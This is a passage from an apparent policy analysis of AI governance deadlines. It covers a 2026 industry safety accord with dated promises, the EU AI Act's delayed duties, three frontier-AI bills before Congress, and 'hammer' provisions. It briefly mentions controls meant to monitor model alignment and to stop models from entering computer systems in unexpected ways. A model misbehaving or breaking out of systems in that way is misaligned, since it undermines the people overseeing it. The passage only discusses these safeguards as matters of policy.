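"Licensing" still seems too strong a word for what is publicly known. A licensing system makes it unlawful to go ahead without approval, and usually has criteria and a way to appeal. The Anthropic case shows what officials might do to a company that refused, but it came seven weeks before they finished the framework, so it can't show how they run the framework now. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how the case affects companies' compliance.

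The deadline got the agencies to write a procedure in 60 days. If Lawfare is right, though, the pressure on developers to use the procedure came from an older power that had no deadline, so the deadline deserves only part of the credit for any testing that follows.

### Sixty days to define "super intelligence"

Trump set another AI deadline on September 29, when he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the government's official language, as The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced. Letters, websites, reports and policy documents must use the new term. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

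For now, the new term covers whatever federal law already defines as AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. He could meet that deadline by sending Congress a draft privately, so the lack of a published definition on November 29 would not prove that he missed it.

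The task matters because a definition can decide which systems a law covers. The early AI inventories had problems partly because agencies interpreted the definition of AI and its exemptions differently. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, agencies might have to list fewer systems, while a broader one could bring in ordinary software. Either change would require Congress to act, and it has no deadline for doing so.

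### The dates the companies accepted

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a separate safety accord. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company, which Stanciuc names as xAI and the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

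The accord had no dates at first. On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On December 3, 65 days after the signing, its leaders met the six companies and agreed on dates.

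Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company promised.

By December 31, 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By January 31, 2027:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

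*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor, which first reported the dates, as writing that the December 3 meeting "adds heft" to the accord. That seems right, up to a point, because the meeting set deadlines, and deadlines make failure visible, as they did with the early AI mandates. Without them, a company that had done nothing by next summer could have said it was still working on the task.

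According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That is closer to AI safety than anything in the June order. So in 2026 the government gave agencies binding deadlines on cybersecurity but relied on a nonbinding agreement to address the risk that models misbehave.

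### Are company dates worth more than agency dates?

Six companies each made five promises, or 30 in all, and 18 are due by the end of December. The companies will probably keep most of them. They helped set the dates, as the worker safety agency OSHA did in the chromium case, where it met both deadlines. The companies also have more money than an agency limited to what Congress gives it, and they have known since September what they would have to do. Several already employ safety researchers, so forming an internal team may take little extra work.

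Agreeing to a date doesn't ensure that it will be met, however. EPA missed most of the dates it had forecast for its own Clean Air Act proposals. A court backed OSHA's timetable, but only the task force backs the companies' dates, and it can respond to a missed date by calling another meeting.

Most of the promises are also about starting something. Companies must hire the auditors by December 31, but none of the five dates is for a finished audit, and Stan points out that nothing sets a deadline for completing one. Most large federal agencies met a similar requirement in 2024 by quickly naming a chief AI officer, but many of the plans that followed contained little. The audits could turn out much the same, because companies hire and pay the auditors, who have no deadline to report.

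The last promise is weaker still, because the companies agreed only to "aim" for a board meeting. A company whose committee met in March instead of January could still have kept that promise.

Outsiders will be able to check some of these promises. The roadmaps have to be announced, so by New Year's Day anyone should be able to see whether all six have been. The other four promises don't explicitly require a company to publish anything. A company might name its auditor for publicity, but the public may not learn what the auditor was allowed to see. Outsiders will be able to check a little more than they can under the June framework, where the government has disclosed almost nothing, but less than under the 2023 order, whose main tasks they could track individually.

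Missing a date has fairly similar consequences under the order and the accord. Nobody can sue in either case, because the order carries the usual disclaimer and the accord is nonbinding. The president can fire an agency head but not the head of Google. However, he has shown that he can use export controls against an AI company, and federal contracts give him further influence over firms that sell to the government.

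The published roadmaps could also create a legal risk that the companies may not have intended. If a company announced safety controls to reassure customers and never put them in place, the FTC, whose chairman helps lead the task force, could argue that the company had deceived them. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which would be hard if the roadmap were vague. Companies therefore have a reason to meet the December 31 deadline with as few specifics as possible.

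## Which ways of writing a directive get it carried out?

A directive seems most likely to get results if it gives each team few tasks, funds them, and requires the agency to publish what it produced. Nobody has tested this by giving agencies similar directives that differ in one feature, so the ratings below are judgments based mostly on the federal cases described above.

| Feature | More tasks finished | More finished on time | Easier for outsiders to check |
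|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer or staged dates | Slightly | Yes | Slightly |
| One named official | Probably | Unclear | Slightly |
| Money for the work | Yes | Probably | No |
| Mandatory publication | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| An outside tracker | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Hammer provision | Probably | Probably | Yes |

### Fewer dates, one official and enough money

Staged dates make agencies more punctual without necessarily making them faster. In the earlier example, a team needs two months to write each of three guidelines, all due in 90 days, so two will be late. If the directive set the dates at two, four and six months instead, all three would be on time, but each would come out on the same day as before. Staging still helps, because it lets the directive's writers put the most urgent guideline first.

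A directive's total number of deadlines matters less than how many fall on one team. Biden's 2023 AI order had 48 tasks due in a single three-month period, but it divided its work among more than 50 federal bodies, and outsiders could confirm that 71 percent of the tasks due by the end of that period had been carried out. Spreading deadlines over time also pushes some work closer to the next election. Trump revoked the order before the last of its three steps on labeling AI-generated content was due.

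The evidence for naming one responsible official is weaker. The 2019 AI order lacked clear assignments, as the White House never listed the agencies that owed a plan, and few posted one. But a clear assignment isn't enough. Trump's December 2025 order made a single department responsible for the list of state AI laws, and the list still hasn't appeared. Naming an official mainly helps Congress and reporters know whom to ask.

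There is better evidence that funding helps agencies carry out directives. Bednar found that agencies with more capacity finish more rules. The FDA reviewed drugs faster after Congress introduced fees and deadlines together, so we can't tell from that case what effect the fees alone would have had.

A June 2026 draft of a frontier AI bill, the Great American AI Act, reflected the same view. It would have authorized $100 million a year for the government's AI testing center, compared with $15 million now, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), or $10 million by another account. It would also have let the center pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. But Congress would still have had to provide the money through a separate appropriations law, and the Yucca Mountain case shows that Congress can set a deadline and then refuse to pay for the work. To avoid this,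 a drafter could have the agency's deadline start running only when the money arrives.

### Publishing the results and keeping count

A duty to publish gives outsiders something to check and, if it comes from a statute, possibly grounds to sue. It is weaker in AI policy because some of the work involves classified tests or weak points in the power grid, which agencies have good reasons to keep secret.

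A directive could deal with this by requiring agencies to publish a one-page notice for every task, giving the completion date, the office responsible and the reason for withholding anything. The notice would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. It would have settled many of the doubtful cases in Stanford's tracker and would answer some of the questions about the 2026 testing framework. It should cover finished tasks as well as late ones, unlike the explanations that agencies send Congress about environmental reviews, which cover only late ones.

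Groups outside the government can stop updating their trackers. Stanford's researchers last updated their tracker of the 2023 order in June 2024, with four months of first-year deadlines still to come. Davis Polk maintained its Dodd-Frank tally for years, presumably because its clients needed to know which rules were coming. Congress could avoid relying on outside groups by telling GAO to score a directive on set dates, and GAO can also see documents that the public can't. But GAO can't force agencies to act on its findings. Two years after it made 35 recommendations about the early AI mandates, agencies had carried out four.

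### What a hammer does

A hammer provision, which takes effect without a lawsuit when an agency misses its deadline, changes who gains from delay. Under an ordinary deadline, a company that dislikes a rule benefits from every month the agency is late. Under the hammer in the 1990 food-labeling law, the draft rule would have become binding if the agency was late, without any of the changes companies had asked for, so they had a reason to want the final version on time. The agency had the same reason if it thought its draft needed work, but if it liked the draft, it could let the date pass.

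The studies of missed deadlines don't give a separate rate for hammers, so the argument for them is based mostly on these incentives. Only Congress can use a hammer to bind companies. A president can tell an agency to hurry, but can't make a proposed rule become law automatically when a deadline passes.

The main objection to a hammer is that it can impose a bad rule. Two documents from the 2023 AI order suggest that the danger depends on what the draft contains. Suppose Congress had written a hammer for each, making the first published draft binding if no final version had appeared by January 2025.

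- **The reporting rule.** Developers of the largest models would have had to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. A badly worded question in the draft would have cost companies some paperwork. The rule would also have been harder for the next president to drop.
- **The misuse guidelines.** Developers would have had to follow NIST's first draft, which a trade group said asked for things nobody yet knew how to do. NIST's second draft partly dealt with the complaint, but the hammer would have made the first one law.

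So a hammer suits a duty to report or publish better than a duty to pass a technical test. Congress could also write the fallback itself. For example, a law might require developers to publish their own safety plans until the agency issues a standard. This would be weaker than a good federal standard but better than nothing, and it would not depend on an agency's unfinished draft.

A harsher hammer would ban the release of new frontier models until the agency had finished its standards. Developers and their customers would then press the agency to finish. But the ban would also let a president stop all such releases by doing nothing, and Congress would come under heavy pressure to lift it before it took effect. Lawmakers in Europe have already given way to similar pressure.

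### Europe's fixed dates

The European Union's 2024 AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Those duties were to start on August 2, 2026, whether or not the technical standards explaining how to meet them were ready.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked two standards bodies in May 2023 to write standards for the act by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the act, so without the standards, companies had little certainty about what would satisfy their duties.

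In June 2026, the European Parliament approved later start dates for the AI Act's duties on high-risk AI, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member governments, gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, 16 months later than planned, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate.

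The original date would have hurt companies, which did not write the standards, and had no direct consequences for the standards bodies. The delay hasn't fixed that. By October 2026 the two bodies had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only bought itself time. Raposo's more basic objection is that the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, which a later date doesn't change. If the remaining standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027.

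Other parts of the same act took effect on schedule. Duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began on August 2, 2025, although the Commission had not requested standards for them. It pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice to follow in the meantime, and the act did not allow fines against them at first. When lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, they also added new prohibitions, which don't need technical standards. These started less than six months later, on December 2, 2026.

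In the United States, a fixed start date probably works if companies could comply on that day even if the government had done nothing. Otherwise companies have a strong argument for postponement, and lawmakers tend to accept it. The REAL ID deadline for driver's licenses was postponed by 17 years.

### The three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on frontier models that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

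| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft, released December 2 |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Government approval needed before release | Yes |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

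The SAFE AI Act has the clearest date. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

AI can change a lot in eighteen months, but that is little time for an agency to write rules. Economically significant rules have taken about two and a half years on average, so if the department had to write its safety standards as ordinary rules and took the average time, it would finish about a year late. The timing could also be politically awkward, because if the bill became law on July 1, 2027, most of it would start on January 1, 2029, 19 days before the next presidential term begins.

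Letting the emergency power start first is good design because that power does not depend on any unfinished standard. The July version of the FRONTIER Act made a similar choice by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Because the number is in the statute, no agency has to define the term before the law can work. But the number may become a poor guide to which models are dangerous, and changing it might take another act of Congress.

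### If the agency misses its date

The bills' supporters have concentrated on consequences for companies. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties for developers and emergency powers for the government, but mentions no consequence for a late agency. Hashim and colleagues don't mention one in their comparison either. If the final texts set no consequence, the ordinary law on deadlines will apply, and a missed deadline will matter only if somebody sues or Congress complains.

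Developers would be most likely to sue, especially under the MONITOR Act, because a late approval would cost them money. Congress could include a clause allowing any person to sue, as it has in several environmental laws, but plaintiffs would still need standing.

Some of the strongest powers in the SAFE AI Act would be almost impossible to enforce through the courts. The bill would let the government's testing center limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities, and so effectively ban fully automated AI research. Because the bill would not require those limits, they would depend on officials wanting to impose them, whatever deadlines the rest of the bill set.

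An approval system also needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer runs out of time. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year and a review takes one team six weeks. One team can finish only eight of the 20 reviews in a year. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the other 12 models are released without review. If it counts as refusal, the backlog grows by 12 models a year, which gives developers a strong reason to attack the law. Three teams could review all 20, so the rule matters much less if Congress funds enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) gave a similar warning about an OpenAI proposal for regulating frontier AI, writing that its gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", where CAISI is the government's testing center.

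The institute also thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers. That favors the SAFE AI Act's design over the other two. With private assessors, the government could hire fewer people, but someone would have to set up the organizations and check their competence before the first test.

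None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so those laws would stay in force if a federal agency were late, though the bills' drafters may not have planned them as a fallback. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill. Depending on when that part took effect, a late agency might have left some developers with no state or federal rule.

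### Is it better to set no dates at all?

The best argument against deadlines for AI rules is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules quickly. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told Capitol Releases that "freezing them in place won't work" and that independent verifiers should compete to check models instead. He was objecting to fixed rules, but a deadline makes the problem worse if it leads an agency to settle a technical question early. The drug studies suggest that rushed work may also be worse.

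Some of the government's AI work went well without a deadline, including the testing institute and the White House's 2026 recommendation to Congress. These examples are a biased sample, though, because undated tasks that nobody started leave no trace.

The opposing view is that voluntary measures stay voluntary unless something forces a decision. In *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists grants that soft law, such as voluntary frameworks and codes of conduct, is quick to write and easy to adopt. But it warns that treating soft law as permanent could lead to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability", and uses Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models as its example of soft law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups made the same case to Senate leaders in September, asking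 for mandatory standards and independent audits. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that only legislation can require independent monitoring of every company.

Soft measures can gain legal weight without a deadline. Texas gave some to NIST's voluntary profile for generative AI, though no federal deadline required it to. But Texas could use the profile because NIST had finished it, on the last day that Biden's order allowed. The misuse guidelines were due the same day, and NIST met that deadline with a draft. A deadline for a final text would have been more useful than one that a draft could satisfy.

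Dated tasks in executive orders have had mixed results in the screening of synthetic DNA purchases. One in Biden's order turned voluntary guidance into a condition of federal funding. One in Trump's order called for a replacement, which suppliers are still waiting for more than a year after the deadline. A hammer, meaning a default that takes effect when an agency misses its deadline, could have prevented the gap by keeping the old requirement in force until a new one was ready.
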